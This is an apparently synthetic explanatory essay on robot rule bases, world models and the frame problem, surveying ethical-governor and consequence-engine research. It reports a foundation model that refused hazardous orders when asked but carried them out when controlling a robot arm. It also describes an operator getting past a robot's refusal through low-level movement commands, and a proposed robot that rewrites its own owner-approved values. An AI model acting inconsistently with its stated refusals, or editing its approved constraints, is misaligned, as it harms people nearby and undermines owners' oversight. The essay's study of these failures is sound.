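# Can an External Rule Base Govern a Robot Without a Common-Sense World Model?

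## What is an external rule base, and what is it meant to do?

An external rule base is a set of rules that people write and amend, and that a robot consults before it acts. It is kept separate from the controller, the software that selects and carries out the robot's actions, so that an owner or safety inspector can read and change the rules without having to understand or rebuild the controller. The main doubt is whether a robot can obey a rule when it understands too little of the scene to notice that the rule applies.

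*Can a humanoid robot clean your house?* (Frandino, 2026) describes a San Francisco company that is betting on humanoid robots to clean homes, in cluttered and unpredictable rooms where earlier automation struggled. Suppose such a robot has the rule "do not give people food that will harm them", and its owner asks it to take a bowl of peanuts to a guest who is allergic to them. Any adult who knew about the allergy would stop. The robot will stop only if several pieces of software supply the right facts at the right moment.

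### Which part supplies which fact

Given the owner's request, the controller proposes to pick up the bowl, carry it to the chair by the window and set it down. A rule layer then checks that proposal against the rule base, and can block it or substitute another action, such as asking the owner first. This check depends on the robot's world model, which is the robot's internal description of its surroundings and whatever it can predict about how they will change.

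| What the robot needs | Part that must supply it |
|---|---|
| People must not get food that will harm them | Rule base |
| The next action puts this bowl in front of this person | Controller |
| The bowl holds peanuts | World model, from a camera or a label |
| The person in the chair is the guest who mentioned an allergy | World model, from memory |
| Peanuts can injure someone with a peanut allergy | World model, from general knowledge |
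| The guest will probably eat what arrives | World model, from prediction |
| The rule therefore forbids this action | Rule layer |

The rule base contributes one line. It has no entry for peanuts, allergies or this guest, and nobody could have written one for every food and visitor.

*LabGuard* (2026), which describes a method for turning written laboratory safety rules into automatic checks, expresses the same dependence in symbols. A grounding model G translates a rule r from ordinary language into a specification z that a machine can check: G(r) = z. While the robot works, a checker E takes the compiled specification, the current state of the laboratory s and the action a that the controller proposes, and returns a verdict v: E(compile(z), s, a) = v, where v is "pass", "modify" or "block". In the peanut case, if the allergy is missing from s, the verdict is "pass", even if r is well worded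 and E has no bugs.

Most useful rules have an applicability condition, which specifies when the rule applies. *Safe Task Completion via Graph-Based Planning for LLM-Powered Robots* (2026) gives the example "never touch a person while holding a knife". The condition is holding a knife, and the forbidden action is touching a person. Without the condition, the rule would be easier to check, but it would stop the robot from helping anyone out of a chair. To use the rule, the robot must link the word "knife" to a particular object in its gripper, a step called grounding. Knives are fairly easy to ground because they have a recognisable shape. The condition in the peanut rule is "that will harm them", which a camera can't identify by shape or colour.

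A robot can get an applicability condition wrong in two ways. In a miss, the rule applies but the robot fails to recognise it, so the allergic guest gets the peanuts. In a false refusal, the robot blocks an action because it wrongly believes a rule applies, perhaps after mistaking chickpeas for peanuts or confusing the guest with someone else at the table. Designers can reduce one error by accepting more of the other. The rule list in *LEASH* (2026) requires a robot to keep track of allergies, doses and earlier heating throughout an interaction, and to hold back when essential safety evidence is missing or conflicting. This protects a guest whose allergy was mentioned an hour before dinner. Read strictly, the list would also stop the robot from serving peanuts to any guest whose medical history it does not know.

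A robot can still cause harm after a rule base has correctly approved its action. Tsai, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety*, trace a robot's delivery of a hot drink through six elements that have to stay connected: the task, the safety requirement people intend, the robot's internal version of that requirement, the evidence about the scene, the action the robot selects or permits, and the physical result. Any of these connections can fail. The robot's version of "do not spill this on anyone" may leave out the dog, or the dog may walk into the route after the check. On their account, passing a check shows only that an action satisfied one representation of the requirement, given the evidence available at one time.

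### Three things called a world model

Whether rules need a world model is harder to settle because researchers use the term "world model" for very different things. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, calls its meaning "surprisingly ambiguous" and finds it used for video generators, learned simulators and models that predict observations and actions together. Zhu defines a world model broadly, as a learned representation of some aspects of an environment's structure, state or dynamics that supports understanding, prediction or decisions. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), by a team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, distinguishes two uses of the term, one centred on understanding, where the model makes explicit the entities and relations in the present situation, and one centred on prediction, where it simulates possible futures.

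For rules, it helps to keep three things apart: a list of objects and relations, a simulator, and common sense.

The object list records what is present and how it is arranged, for example that a bowl of peanuts is on the table and a person sits by the window. A simulator uses such a description to predict the result of an action. *An architecture for ethical robots* (2016) describes a system with a simulator at its centre. The system's prediction module runs models of the robot's controller, human behaviour and the world together to predict the outcome of a candidate action. An evaluation module then judges the outcome and can prevent or enforce the action.

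A robot can have a good object list and still predict badly. In an example from Tsai and colleagues, someone asks a robot to move a desk lamp whose cord has caught around the handle of a glass pitcher near the table's edge. The arm can follow a path that never touches the pitcher and still drag it to the floor. If the robot has no record that the cord passes through the handle, the error is in its object list. If it has the record and pulls anyway, the error comes later, perhaps in predicting what a tight cord does, or in forming or enforcing a constraint from that prediction.

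A simulator of this sort could handle the pitcher and fail with the peanuts. It might predict the path of the bowl to the millimetre, and even the guest's hand reaching in, but contain nothing about immune systems. It would lack common sense, meaning broad everyday knowledge of objects, people, causes and intentions that nobody listed for the task. Most adults know about allergies without having studied medicine. *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (Sinha, Dixit and colleagues, 2026) gives three examples of what it calls semantic safety failures: serving peanuts to an allergic person, handing an uncut blueberry to a one-year-old, and leaving a blanket on a space heater. Traditional robot safety defines a set of forbidden physical states, such as collisions, and keeps the robot out of them. Positions and forces do not reveal the danger of the blueberry, and Sinha and colleagues consider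 a full list of such cases infeasible. They do not draw a sharp line between semantic and physical hazards, since a blanket on a heater ends in a physical fire. Instead, they place hazards on a spectrum, according to how much the judgment depends on context and how long the harm takes to arrive.

Foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data such as text and images and used for many tasks, now hold a great deal of this knowledge, but they can fail to apply it. Grover (2026), in *Refuses When Asked, Complies When Acting*, put OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in control of a small robot arm and gave it three orders with obvious dangers: to put a knife in a toy basket, chocolate on a cat's platter, and vitamins in a children's snack bowl. The model never refused in 15 trials. It completed the harmful act in four and tried in the other eleven, but failed to handle the objects correctly.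 Grover then gave the same model the camera images from the start of each trial and asked whether it would carry out the order. It declined all 15 orders and accepted all 15 harmless orders that served as controls. During the trials, the robot's control loop had prompted the model only for the next motion towards the user's goal.

The test used one model on one robot arm, and the wording of each order made the danger clear, so the numbers will not carry over to other robots. But the result suggests that part of a rule layer's job may be to ensure that a person or system asks whether an order is dangerous.

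Common sense also doesn't make up for missing evidence. Sinha and colleagues point out that a robot without a sense of smell cannot detect spoiled milk before serving it, so it could serve the milk even if it knew every fact about food poisoning.

### Two questions in one

With these meanings separated, the title asks more than one question. A rule-governed robot plainly needs some world model. A rule with an applicability condition is useless unless the robot has something to test the condition against, and in the *LabGuard* formula the checker has nothing to check without s. Even a simple speed limit requires a reading of the robot's speed.

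The disputed question is whether the world model must contain common sense. In a canteen where every tray has a machine-readable list of ingredients and every diner has a card listing their allergies, a robot could obey a rule against serving peanuts to people allergic to them by comparing the two lists, without knowing what a peanut is. This works because people used their own common sense beforehand to decide which facts would matter and put them in a form the robot could detect. In a private home, nobody has done that work. Much of the disagreement is about how many situations such preparation can cover, and what should handle the rest.

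### Asimov's laws, and what "reliable" could mean

The best-known rules for robots come from fiction. The writer Isaac Asimov and his editor John W. Campbell formulated the Three Laws of Robotics in 1940, and the laws first appeared in the story "Runaround" in 1942. Under the First Law, a robot may not injure a human being or, by doing nothing, let one come to harm. The Second Law requires it to obey human orders unless they conflict with the First. The Third requires it to protect its own existence unless that conflicts with the First or Second.

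Half a century later, Clarke (1993), in *Asimov's Laws of Robotics*, a two-part article for engineers, treated the stories as thought experiments in design. Asimov's fictional engineers built the laws into the robots' brains, so the laws were not an external rule base. Clarke saw a problem with that kind of design: values change, and people will struggle to replace old ones whose effects are scattered across a system rather than kept in a separate module. This is still one of the better arguments for keeping rules separate.

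Less encouragingly, Clarke also found that a robot must judge whether, and how far, a law applies to its situation. In Asimov's first robot story, a robot weighs one harm against another and snatches a child out of a tractor's path so hard that it knocks the breath out of her. A robot with no training in first aid might move an accident victim and break the person's spinal cord, even with the First Law intact in its memory. Clarke argued that laws can work only as part of a system that also gathers data and analyses decisions, and that weak perception or reasoning would undermine them. Clarke concluded by rejecting the idea that a set of rules can reliably constrain robots. The evidence deserves some caution, because Asimov needed ambiguities to make plots and his stories cannot show how often such failures would occur.

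How much Clarke's verdict rules out depends on the word "reliably", which can set three quite different standards.

The strictest standard is no violations, meaning that no guest ever receives food that harms them. Nobody can promise this in an open household, if only because some guests do not know their own allergies.

A second standard is a known rate of violations that is low enough for people to accept. Engineers usually hold brakes and smoke alarms to this standard. Establishing the rate takes a lot of testing. Grover's 15 refusals out of 15 give a 95% confidence interval of 80% to 100%. To support a violation rate below one in a thousand at the same confidence level, a robot would need about 3,000 trials without a violation, and the result would apply only to scenes like those tested.

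The weakest standard requires only that the robot commit no violation that it would recognise. Clarke found it in Asimov's novel *The Naked Sun*. One robot, on a human's order, adds a chemical to a glass of milk. Another robot, unaware of this, serves the milk, and the drinker dies. A character complains that the First Law forbids a robot only what "to its knowledge" would injure someone. By this standard, the home robot that never heard about the allergy has kept its rule. The standard is somewhat useful for finding faults, because it distinguishes a robot that ignores its rules from one that misunderstands the situation. But it gives guests almost no assurance, because a robot can meet it by recognising fewer violations.

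Researchers working on real machines took up the case for written principles in the 2000s. In 2007 the computer scientist Michael Anderson and the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson, who later built a robot that reminds patients to take their medication, called for machines that represent ethical principles explicitly. They argued that a machine whose good conduct is merely programmed in cannot justify a choice by citing a principle, and has nothing to guide it in situations its programmers did not foresee. They set aside the problem of how a machine would gather the information it needs for a decision, which they regarded as a large challenge of its own, but that problem is nearly the whole difficulty with the peanut rule.

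*Machine Ethics, the Frame Problem, and Theory of Mind* argues that even a rule against knocking over other people's soda-can towers runs into the frame problem, the difficulty of working out which of countless facts an action changes and which of them matter. Defenders of narrow systems answer that rules are enough wherever people can list the relevant facts in advance and sensors can detect them. Others rely on foundation models to supply the missing common sense and match written rules to the scene. Some of these people give the model a robot constitution, a rule base in ordinary language, while others doubt that a model with enough common sense needs one. Supporters of separate rules value being able to inspect and change them without touching the controller. Sinha and colleagues see merit in layered designs but warn that layers with mismatched representations or timing can together produce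 unsafe behaviour that no layer would produce alone.

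## How have robots with a separate rule layer found out what was happening around them?

People have mostly told these robots what was happening around them. The engineers who built rule layers concentrated on what a robot should do once it had the facts, and they supplied many of the facts themselves through maps, motion-tracking cameras and code. Ronald Arkin's ethical governor, a rule layer for armed robots, checks a proposed attack against a list of logical conditions. Alan Winfield's consequence engine simulates a robot's possible actions and scores the results. Erik Sandewall's Moral Belief System, which is only a proposal, would give a robot a set of values to apply and, over time, revise.

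### The ethical governor

Arkin and colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology built the governor in the late 2000s to keep an armed robot within the laws of war. In their survey of machines that reason about ethics, *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning*, Dennis and Fisher (2018) note that Arkin's team generally gets the credit for the first working system of this kind. The name comes from James Watt's governor, which kept a steam engine within safe limits.

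The governor sits between the controller and the hardware that carries out its commands. It checks only proposed actions that could kill, and either lets them through or changes them into non-lethal ones. If it intervenes, it notifies the planning software and the human operator of the rule that blocked the action.

Its rules are a clear case of an external rule base. Each rule is a record with a description in plain language, a note of its legal origin, a switch that makes it active or inactive, and a logical formula for the software to evaluate. Rules from the laws of war sit in a long-term store, and changing them requires a special two-key permission. The rules of engagement for a particular mission sit in a short-term store. One record forbids attacks on cultural property, such as religious buildings and historic monuments. Its formula is:

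TargetDiscriminated AND TargetWithinProxOfCulturalLandmark

The first term means that the robot has identified the target with enough certainty, and the second means that the target is near a cultural landmark. Together they form the rule's applicability condition, which the software can evaluate only after some other component has determined whether each term is true.

A stage called evidential reasoning makes that decision. It converts sensor data, target information, the controller's proposed action, the mission's boundaries and any outside intelligence into short logical assertions such as "target within kill zone". It posts these assertions to a shared store called the evidence blackboard and recomputes them each time the controller proposes an action.

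In the next step, constraint application, an interpreter checks the assertions against every active rule, starting with the prohibitions. If any prohibition's formula is true, the governor blocks the attack. Otherwise, the interpreter checks for an obligation, such as an instruction to engage enemy convoys, because in this design the absence of a prohibition is not enough to justify killing. If no obligation applies, the robot holds its fire. If one does, the governor searches for a weapon and release position that would destroy the target with as little collateral damage as possible. It still blocks the attack if the damage would be too great for the target's military importance, which people rate from 1 to 5.

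The governor depends on the perceptual system to supply a pair (p, λ) for each relevant thing in the scene, where p is a class, such as "combatant" or "non-combatant", and λ measures how certain the classification is. Before the mission, people set a threshold τ for each class. If λ falls below τ, the robot may not attack, though it could manoeuvre to get a better look.

The threshold protects civilians when the perceptual system is unsure, but not when it is confident and wrong. If the threshold is 0.95 and the system labels a wedding party "combatant" with a certainty of 0.98, the robot can reason correctly from that label and still kill the guests. Missing evidence can also defeat a prohibition, because it blocks an attack only when its formula is true. If a hospital is absent from the robot's data, no assertion about it reaches the blackboard, and the rule that protects hospitals has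 no effect. The peanut rule failed in the same way when the allergy was missing from the world model.

Dennis and Fisher report that Arkin's team explicitly relied on a major assumption, that a robot could accurately tell targets apart despite the fog of war and attach a measure of uncertainty. The team expected engineers to achieve this eventually. In the meantime, its case studies provided the information as part of each scenario.

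They ran those scenarios in a simulator, with a drone whose controller would attack any enemy it identified. In one, enemy soldiers had gathered for a funeral in a cemetery inside a designated kill zone. The evidence stage asserted, among other things, that the target was a muster of troops, that the drone had identified it, and that it was inside the kill zone and near a cultural landmark. The last assertion triggered the prohibition on attacking cultural property, so the governor suppressed the attack.

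The result is good, but none of the assertions the team lists is about a funeral. The mourners were safe because they were standing in a cemetery. If they had buried their dead in an unmarked field, this rule would have allowed the attack, and perhaps only a person watching the drone's video would have noticed the funeral.

The other scenario placed an enemy convoy among a hospital, a crowded apartment building and a parked taxi. The governor rejected release positions that would have damaged either building. It found a position from which a 500-pound bomb would spare both, though the blast might harm anyone in the taxi. The team entered hypothetical blast radii for the calculation, which also required the hospital to be identified. A robot over a real town would have to identify the hospital from a map that someone had kept up to date, or from its own cameras.

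Matthias (2011), in *Algorithmic moral control of war robots*, called the idea of an ethical governor misleading and dangerous because such algorithms do not properly address the moral problems they are supposed to solve. That objection would stand even if the sensors were perfect. Perception is a narrower problem, which engineers can reduce by choosing an easier setting. Dennis and Fisher describe a later governor, from the same laboratory, that monitors conversations between a patient with Parkinson's disease and a caregiver. People with the disease often lose control of their facial muscles, so a caregiver can miss signals that a face would normally give. The governor looks for cues such as raised voices and responds with a remark or a gesture. A raised voice is far easier to detect than a combatant, although people may also speak loudly because someone is hard of hearing.

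### The consequence engine

The governor needs a category, such as "cultural landmark", for everything its rules protect. Winfield, a roboticist at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory, wanted a robot to work out for itself that someone was about to get hurt. Winfield (2025), in *How to make an ethical robot, and why we probably shouldn't*, recalls thinking until 2014 that a robot could not choose its actions by ethical rules. A simple case changed Winfield's mind. If you see someone about to walk into a hole in the pavement, you will probably try to stop them, and you can do so only because you can predict the fall. Robotics laboratories already routinely tested robot programs in simulators, which predict what moving bodies will do. Winfield's idea was to run a simulator as part of the robot's own control system.

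The resulting consequence engine runs alongside the controller, and its simulator includes an exact copy of that controller. Every half-second, the engine loads the current positions, simulates each action the robot could take next, and gives each outcome a danger score for the robot and for the human. A score of 0 means safe, 4 means a low-speed collision and 10 means a fall into the hole. Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014), in *Towards an Ethical Robot*, illustrate the scoring with a robot and a human who are both heading for a hole:

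| Robot's next action | Danger to robot | Danger to human | Predicted result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead and left | 0 | 10 | The robot avoids the hole and the human falls in |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall in |
| Ahead and right | 4 | 4 | The robot collides with the human before the fall |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | The robot is safe and the human falls in |

A separate piece of logic then applies one rule. If the human is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot takes an action that is safe for itself. Otherwise, it takes the action that is least dangerous for the human. In this case, the robot goes ahead and to the right and bumps into the person. Winfield and colleagues point out that this closely matches Asimov's First Law, including its ban on allowing harm through inaction. The consequence engine can steer the robot towards an action that its ordinary goal would never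 have led it to take, whereas a layer that could only veto actions would not help the person at the edge of the hole.

The rule is outside the controller, but it is harder to amend than Arkin's records because it is program code. Winfield describes it as hard-wired. Still, an inspector could read it in a minute, and somebody with access could rewrite it almost as quickly. In a later experiment, changing one line of code made an ethical layer harmful.

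Winfield and colleagues tested the consequence engine on small wheeled robots called e-pucks. One robot, named A after Asimov, had the engine. Another, H, stood in for a human. H drove forwards and turned aside when its infrared sensors detected an obstacle. The robots moved in an arena of 220 by 180 centimetres containing a hole 60 centimetres square.

The hole existed only in software, so no camera or touch sensor could have found it. Winfield (2014) explains in *Towards an Ethical Robot*, a blog post with the same title as the paper, that the team told A where the hole was. A motion-capture system tracked both robots and gave A their positions and headings, and A used its own infrared sensors only to avoid nearby obstacles.

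With the facts supplied, the remaining problem was speed. The simulator ran on a laptop linked to the robot by Wi-Fi and worked at about 600 times real time, so it could simulate about 300 seconds of movement in half a second. The team looked 10 seconds ahead for each action, which let them simulate about 30 actions in every cycle. They laid a grid of 30 points over the area around the hole and the robot's goal, and treated a move to each point as a possible action.

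When A was alone, it drove around the hole to its goal in every run. In every run where H was heading for the hole, A left its route, cut in front of H and set off H's collision avoidance, which turned H away.

The team then added another "human", H2, and sent both towards the hole from the same distance. In 33 runs, A rescued one 16 times, both 3 times and neither 14 times. In many of the failures, A had enough time to reach one of the "humans". Videos showed that it started towards one, turned towards the other and arrived too late for both, which Winfield calls dithering.

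A let both "humans" fall in 14 times because the engine made a new decision every half-second and kept no record of the previous one. Poor sensing did not cause these failures, since the tracking system followed every robot throughout. Keeping no record helped in the simpler trial, because each new decision corrected small errors in A's prediction of where H was going.

The 58% success rate is weak evidence of how well the method works in general, because Winfield and colleagues designed the dilemma to give the engine no basis for favouring either "human". A succeeded when small chance differences in timing and position put one of them in danger slightly earlier. The team could have added a tie-breaking rule but chose not to because they thought ethicists should decide on it.

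The engine modelled H as continuing at its current speed and heading. It also relied on a world model that the team had programmed in advance, so A could not respond to changes in its environment. For example, a robot built this way would have kept rescuing people from a real hole even after someone had laid a plank across it.

In an article in the electronics magazine Elektor, Winfield wrote that the method works provided the robot can sense the world well enough and accurately reproduce what it senses in its internal model. In these experiments, the tracking system and the programmers met that condition for the robot.

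### The Ethical Layer

*An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition* (Vanderelst and Winfield, 2017) describes a more difficult simulation task. Besides predicting where a "human" would end up, the robot had to infer where the "human" wanted to go and take account of spoken orders. Vanderelst and Winfield called the result the Ethical Layer and used it to implement Asimov's three laws, in order of priority, on a humanoid robot.

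The experimenters used two NAO robots, which are small humanoids, in an arena of 3 by 2.5 metres. The blue robot had the Ethical Layer and the red one played the human. Two small tables marked locations A and B, and the experimenters declared one of them dangerous. Both robots wore helmets with reflective beads, and four overhead cameras tracked the beads to give each robot's position and orientation 30 times a second. The tables had their own patterns of beads.

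About once a second, the robot went through the following steps:

1. It compared the direction of the red robot's gaze with the directions of the two tables, and took the closer match to be the red robot's goal.
2. It listed up to five places to go: the two tables and three points along the red robot's expected path. It dropped any point that it could not reach before the red robot did.
3. For each remaining place, it simulated both robots walking in straight lines and stopping if they came within half a metre of each other.
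4. It scored each predicted outcome, and changed its own destination if the best option beat the next best by at least 0.2.

The safety score for the "human" depends only on d, the predicted final distance in metres from the dangerous location:

safety = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(d − 0.25)))

Someone who ends up exactly at the dangerous spot scores about 0.08, and someone half a metre away scores about 0.92. The "human" counts as safe only if the score is above 0.75, which means being more than about 36 centimetres from the spot. The robot considers its own safety and any order it has received only if the "human" counts as safe; otherwise it considers only the "human". Vanderelst and Winfield chose the constants in the formula arbitrarily, and report that other values gave similar results.

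The 0.2 margin in the last step stops the robot from switching between options that are almost equally good. It might also have reduced the earlier robot's dithering, but none of the new experiments put two "humans" in danger at once.

The blue robot ran the same code in all four experiments. In the first, its default goal was the dangerous table, nobody was at risk and there was no order, so the rule layer sent it to the safe table. In the second, the red robot, which played the "human", ordered it to go to the dangerous table, and it went. In the third, the red robot headed for the dangerous table itself, and the blue robot intercepted it, coming closer to the danger than the red robot did. The fourth combined an order with a threat to the red robot. The blue robot disobeyed long enough to stop the red robot, then carried out the order.

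*An architecture for ethical robots* includes an extra run that tested for unnecessary intervention. The red robot walked to the same table as in the last experiment, but this time the table was safe. The blue robot did not intervene and followed its order. This check was useful because a layer that stopped people whenever they walked anywhere would also have passed the rescue tests.

The experiments were a clear success as a test of how to rank safety, obedience and self-preservation, but they were a much easier test of perception. The programmers had made both robots turn their heads towards wherever they were going, so gaze always reliably showed the red robot's goal. People, by contrast, also look at their phones, at each other and at things they don't intend to approach. The programmers had also specified that the "human" would walk in a straight line, stop half a metre from an obstacle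 and want its orders followed. The experimenters, rather than the robot, determined which table was dangerous, and they could move the danger to the other table between experiments by changing a setting.

Vanderelst and Winfield had good reason to use simulation, because a simulator can predict the result of an arrangement of people and objects that nobody has seen before, whereas a list of known dangers covers only what its writers thought of. Their robot did this in a small way when it calculated interceptions for positions that nobody had listed. But a simulator that predicts movement can find only new ways of reaching hazards already included in it.

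Vanderelst and Winfield did not claim that the human model in these tests would be adequate for ordinary life. *An architecture for ethical robots* calls a general and reliable model of human behaviour a "daunting challenge", and suggests smaller models for particular settings, such as a factory floor or a road. The paper cites two encouraging examples, a shopping assistant that predicts when to approach a customer and a nursing robot that estimates a patient's comfort while lifting the patient out of bed. Each robot needs to predict only a few things about people.

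The preprint also sets two conditions for using the architecture outside a laboratory. People must be able to express the desired behaviour as a rule about outcomes, and the robot must be able to predict those outcomes accurately enough. The preprint gives the example of a robot that reminds patients to take their medicine and has to decide whether to accept a refusal. A simple rule would have the robot keep reminding the patient as long as the expected harm of missing a dose is above some threshold. The robot would get the expected harm from a health worker or a database. That seems a sensible way to build such a robot, and a person again supplies the fact the rule depends on.

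*On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*, by Bremner, Dennis and colleagues, describes a later version that puts the rules in a separate decision module and writes them as explicit logic. It also adds a planner that can propose new actions when the existing ones are inadequate, and a recorder like an aircraft's black box. This brings the design closer to an external rule base, since a person can follow the reasoning from rule to action. The module reasons from "beliefs", the team's term for the robot's possibly incorrect information about its environment. The team accepts the limit this implies, arguing that in an unpredictable world nobody can show that a robot always does the right thing, only that it acts for the right reasons. The same limit applies to formal verification, the mathematical checking of a program against a specification, which Dennis, Fisher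 and Winfield (2015) had already tried on a simplified consequence engine in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*.

Eleven years after the e-puck trials, Winfield wrote that no ethical robots were yet in real-world use, and probably would not be for some years.

### The Moral Belief System

Sandewall, a Swedish computer scientist, published the Moral Belief System in 2019. It grew out of the question of whether the Universal Declaration of Human Rights could apply to intelligent robots. The Declaration grants freedoms but also limits them to protect other people's rights and meet the "just requirements of morality". A robot it covered would therefore need some way to restrain its own actions.

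Sandewall starts with an idealised robot. Its perception system builds and updates the world model from sensor readings. A planning and action system, which corresponds roughly to the controller, suggests actions, predicts their effects and carries them out. The Moral Belief System works beside it and consists of a collection of value statements and software that applies them. A value statement labels an action or a condition in the robot's world as good or bad, perhaps on a graded scale.

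In a simple robot, the system filters the list of suggested actions. In a robot that plans, it checks at more than one stage. Suppose the goal is to give a guest something to eat. The robot first checks that the goal is compatible with its values. The planner then proposes several ways to achieve it, and the robot compares the predicted side effects of each plan with its value statements. If a side effect is unacceptable, the robot must drop or change the plan. This second check is valuable because most of the harm a household robot could do would be a side effect of some harmless errand.

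Sandewall says more about how the value statements should change than about where the first ones come from. People would have to translate the articles of the Declaration by hand into value statements and rules of behaviour, because the software probably couldn't handle the articles themselves. The robot would then do much of the maintenance. It could watch what people and other robots do, assess the consequences by its own values, and revise a value that turned out badly. It could discuss events with others, as people do when they argue about whether somebody behaved well. In Sandewall's engineering version of a bad conscience, it could also look back on its own actions, judge that it should have acted differently, and change its values.

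Revision can make the stored values inconsistent. Sandewall thinks the store should not contain a value if adopting it leads to results that the same store labels bad. The software would have to check this repeatedly, since every new observation could introduce a conflict. Sandewall therefore proposes something like a reason-maintenance system, an established AI tool that tracks which assumptions each conclusion rests on, so that it can withdraw a conclusion when its support disappears. Preventing every inconsistency would be very difficult, so Sandewall suggests that the robot use reasoning methods that tolerate some of them. Sandewall also proposes a general limit, borrowed from Kant, that the store should contain only values that almost all humans and robots could adopt without significant bad results.

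A store that the robot can edit is not quite an external rule base, because the value statements in it could change after the owner approves them. The owner could still read the statements, which most learning systems don't allow, but would have to keep checking them for changes.

The design relies heavily on the world model. Sandewall notes that if a value statement forbids an action in some type of situation, both the action and the situation should be expressed in the world model's terms. Predicted effects must also be in the categories that the robot's senses use. These requirements limit what the robot can have values about. If the world model has terms for bowls, chairs and people but none for allergies, someone can add a statement that allergic reactions are bad, but no situation will ever match it.

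Sandewall wants an advanced robot's world model to include distant objects, past events and expected events as well as the objects in view. For something like empathy, the robot would have to interpret what it observes in people through a model of itself and its own experiences. Sandewall offers these as first approximations and does not explain how a perception system would produce them.

The robot's inclinations could also affect its world model. Sandewall suggests that when these inclinations conflict, the robot might conclude that its world model is wrong and reconsider part of it. Sometimes that would be right, as when a robot has classified a nurse's injection as an assault and should re-examine the scene before it intervenes. However, the same mechanism could remove a fact that is correct but inconvenient, such as the allergy that keeps the robot from completing an errand.

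Sandewall reported no implementation, so there are no trial results. Sandewall warns that the system is useful only where situations are too varied for designers to work out the right behaviour in advance, and that nobody can be sure beforehand that the robot's interventions there will do good. Where designers can work out the right behaviour, they can program it directly, and the robot needs no moral judgement. Sandewall imagines a robot with too much morality and autonomy for its common sense. It watches a public place and can file a report or send in a task force whenever it judges that something bad is about to happen.

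### What each design leaves to perception

| | Ethical governor | Consequence engine and Ethical Layer | Moral Belief System |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the rules sit | In two databases that people can read and amend | In program code outside the controller | In a store of value statements that the robot can revise |
| What the rule layer receives | A proposed attack, with assertions about the target and its surroundings | Possible actions, with the position and movement of everyone nearby | Suggested actions, goals or plans, with their predicted effects |
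| What it can do | Block lethal force, or choose another weapon or release position | Redirect the robot | Reject an action or goal, and reject or change a plan |
| What people supplied | Mission boundaries, weapon data and the facts of each scenario | The location of the danger, a simple model of human movement, and the tracking system | Nothing yet, though people would translate rights into the first value statements |
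| What a robot outside the laboratory would have to perceive | Who is a combatant, and which places have protection | What is dangerous, where people are, and where they intend to go | Every kind of situation that its values mention |

More general rules leave more work to perception. The governor needs a short list of categories, though telling combatants from civilians is among the hardest classification tasks for a machine. The Bristol robots need fewer categories because they rely partly on simulation, but they need an accurate model of how people move. The Moral Belief System would need to recognise anything a person might have a moral opinion about.

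Other systems from the same period had similar help. In ETHAN, which reasoned about emergencies involving unmanned aircraft, each plan came labelled with the ethical principles it would violate, so the reasoner only had to compare labels. GenEth, which learned from the judgements of medical ethicists, began with scenarios that people had written by hand. Dennis and Fisher observe that the case studies for such systems used either very simple evidential reasoning or an oracle, a source that supplies the right information in the right form. They consider evidential reasoning a particularly neglected part of the field. Researchers studying ethical decisions had good reason to skip it, since otherwise they would have had to solve computer vision first.

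Dennis and Fisher propose a single arbiter that holds the ethical rules and draws on several evidential reasoners, each responsible for one kind of concern. A simulator could be the reasoner for physical safety, which it handles well. It would be little use for privacy within a family, or for judging whether an action overrides somebody's free choice, because those do not depend on where people and objects end up.

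The robot would have to ask about some of these concerns. Dennis and Fisher give the example of a support robot in the home of someone who smokes. People are entitled to smoke in their own homes, but it matters that they know the risks, and a camera can't detect whether they do. The robot could check once that the owner understands the risks, and then let the owner smoke without interrupting.

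## What must a robot know to obey one simple rule?

To follow a rule, a robot has to know what its next movement will change. This is difficult even when the rule is short and the room is nearly empty. The computer scientists John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes named this difficulty the frame problem in 1969.

### The frame problem

McCarthy and Hayes wanted computers to plan by logical proof. Programmers would write down what was true at the start and what each action did, and the computer would deduce what would be true at the end. In one of their examples, a person with a telephone looks up a number and dials it, and the computer should be able to prove that a conversation follows. The proof failed because the premises didn't guarantee that the person still had the telephone after looking up the number.

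The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* gives a simpler case, in which someone paints an object blue and then moves it to the garden. In ordinary logic, we can conclude that the object is in the garden, but not that it is still blue, unless the programmer adds that moving an object doesn't change its colour. With M actions and N properties, the programmer may have to write almost M × N such statements about what stays the same. A robot with 50 actions and 200 properties to track would need nearly 10,000.

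The natural shortcut is to assume that nothing has changed unless there is evidence that it has. Logicians took years to make this precise, because in classical logic a new fact can never cancel an old conclusion, and the shortcut has endless exceptions. According to the encyclopedia entry, this technical version of the problem is more or less solved. But the robot can safely use the shortcut only after it has found everything that did change. If it takes a cup with a spoon in it from a cupboard, the spoon has moved too.

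The philosopher Daniel Dennett made this wider difficulty famous in *Cognitive Wheels* (1984) with a story about three robots. The first, R1, must rescue its spare battery from a room with a time bomb in it. The battery is on a wagon, so R1 pulls the wagon out. R1 knows the bomb is on the wagon too, but has not worked out that the bomb will come along. Its designers then build R1D1, which deduces the side effects of its plans. The bomb goes off when R1D1 has just proved that pulling the wagon will not change the colour of the walls. Their last model, R2D1, sorts consequences into relevant and irrelevant ones, but its bomb explodes while it is still listing the thousands it should ignore.

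A robot therefore has to find the consequences that matter without examining all the others. More knowledge doesn't solve this problem. Dennett imagines an R1D1 that knows the exact probability of every effect of its action, including a probability of 0.997 that the bomb will stay on the moving wagon. The robot would still have to pick that fact out from facts about squeaking wheels and the absence of elephants.

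A robot needs a surprising amount of knowledge to obey one very simple prohibition, even though knowing which outcome to look for should make its search easier.

### The robot and the red tower

In *Machine Ethics, the Frame Problem, and Theory of Mind* (2012), Gordon Briggs, then at Tufts University, describes a thought experiment about a robot with one simple rule: it must not knock down a tower that does not belong to its operator. The robot stands in a room with several towers of drink cans in different colours, and it knows who owns each one. The operator owns every tower except the red one, whose owner is away. Given the right facts, software can apply this rule perfectly by checking a list, so any violation must come from the facts it receives rather than the rule.

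The robot, M1, refuses a direct order to knock down a red tower of cans. The operator then uses basic movement commands instead, positioning M1 in front of the tower and telling it to go straight. M1 drives into the tower because nobody had told it that going straight with a tower directly ahead will destroy the tower.

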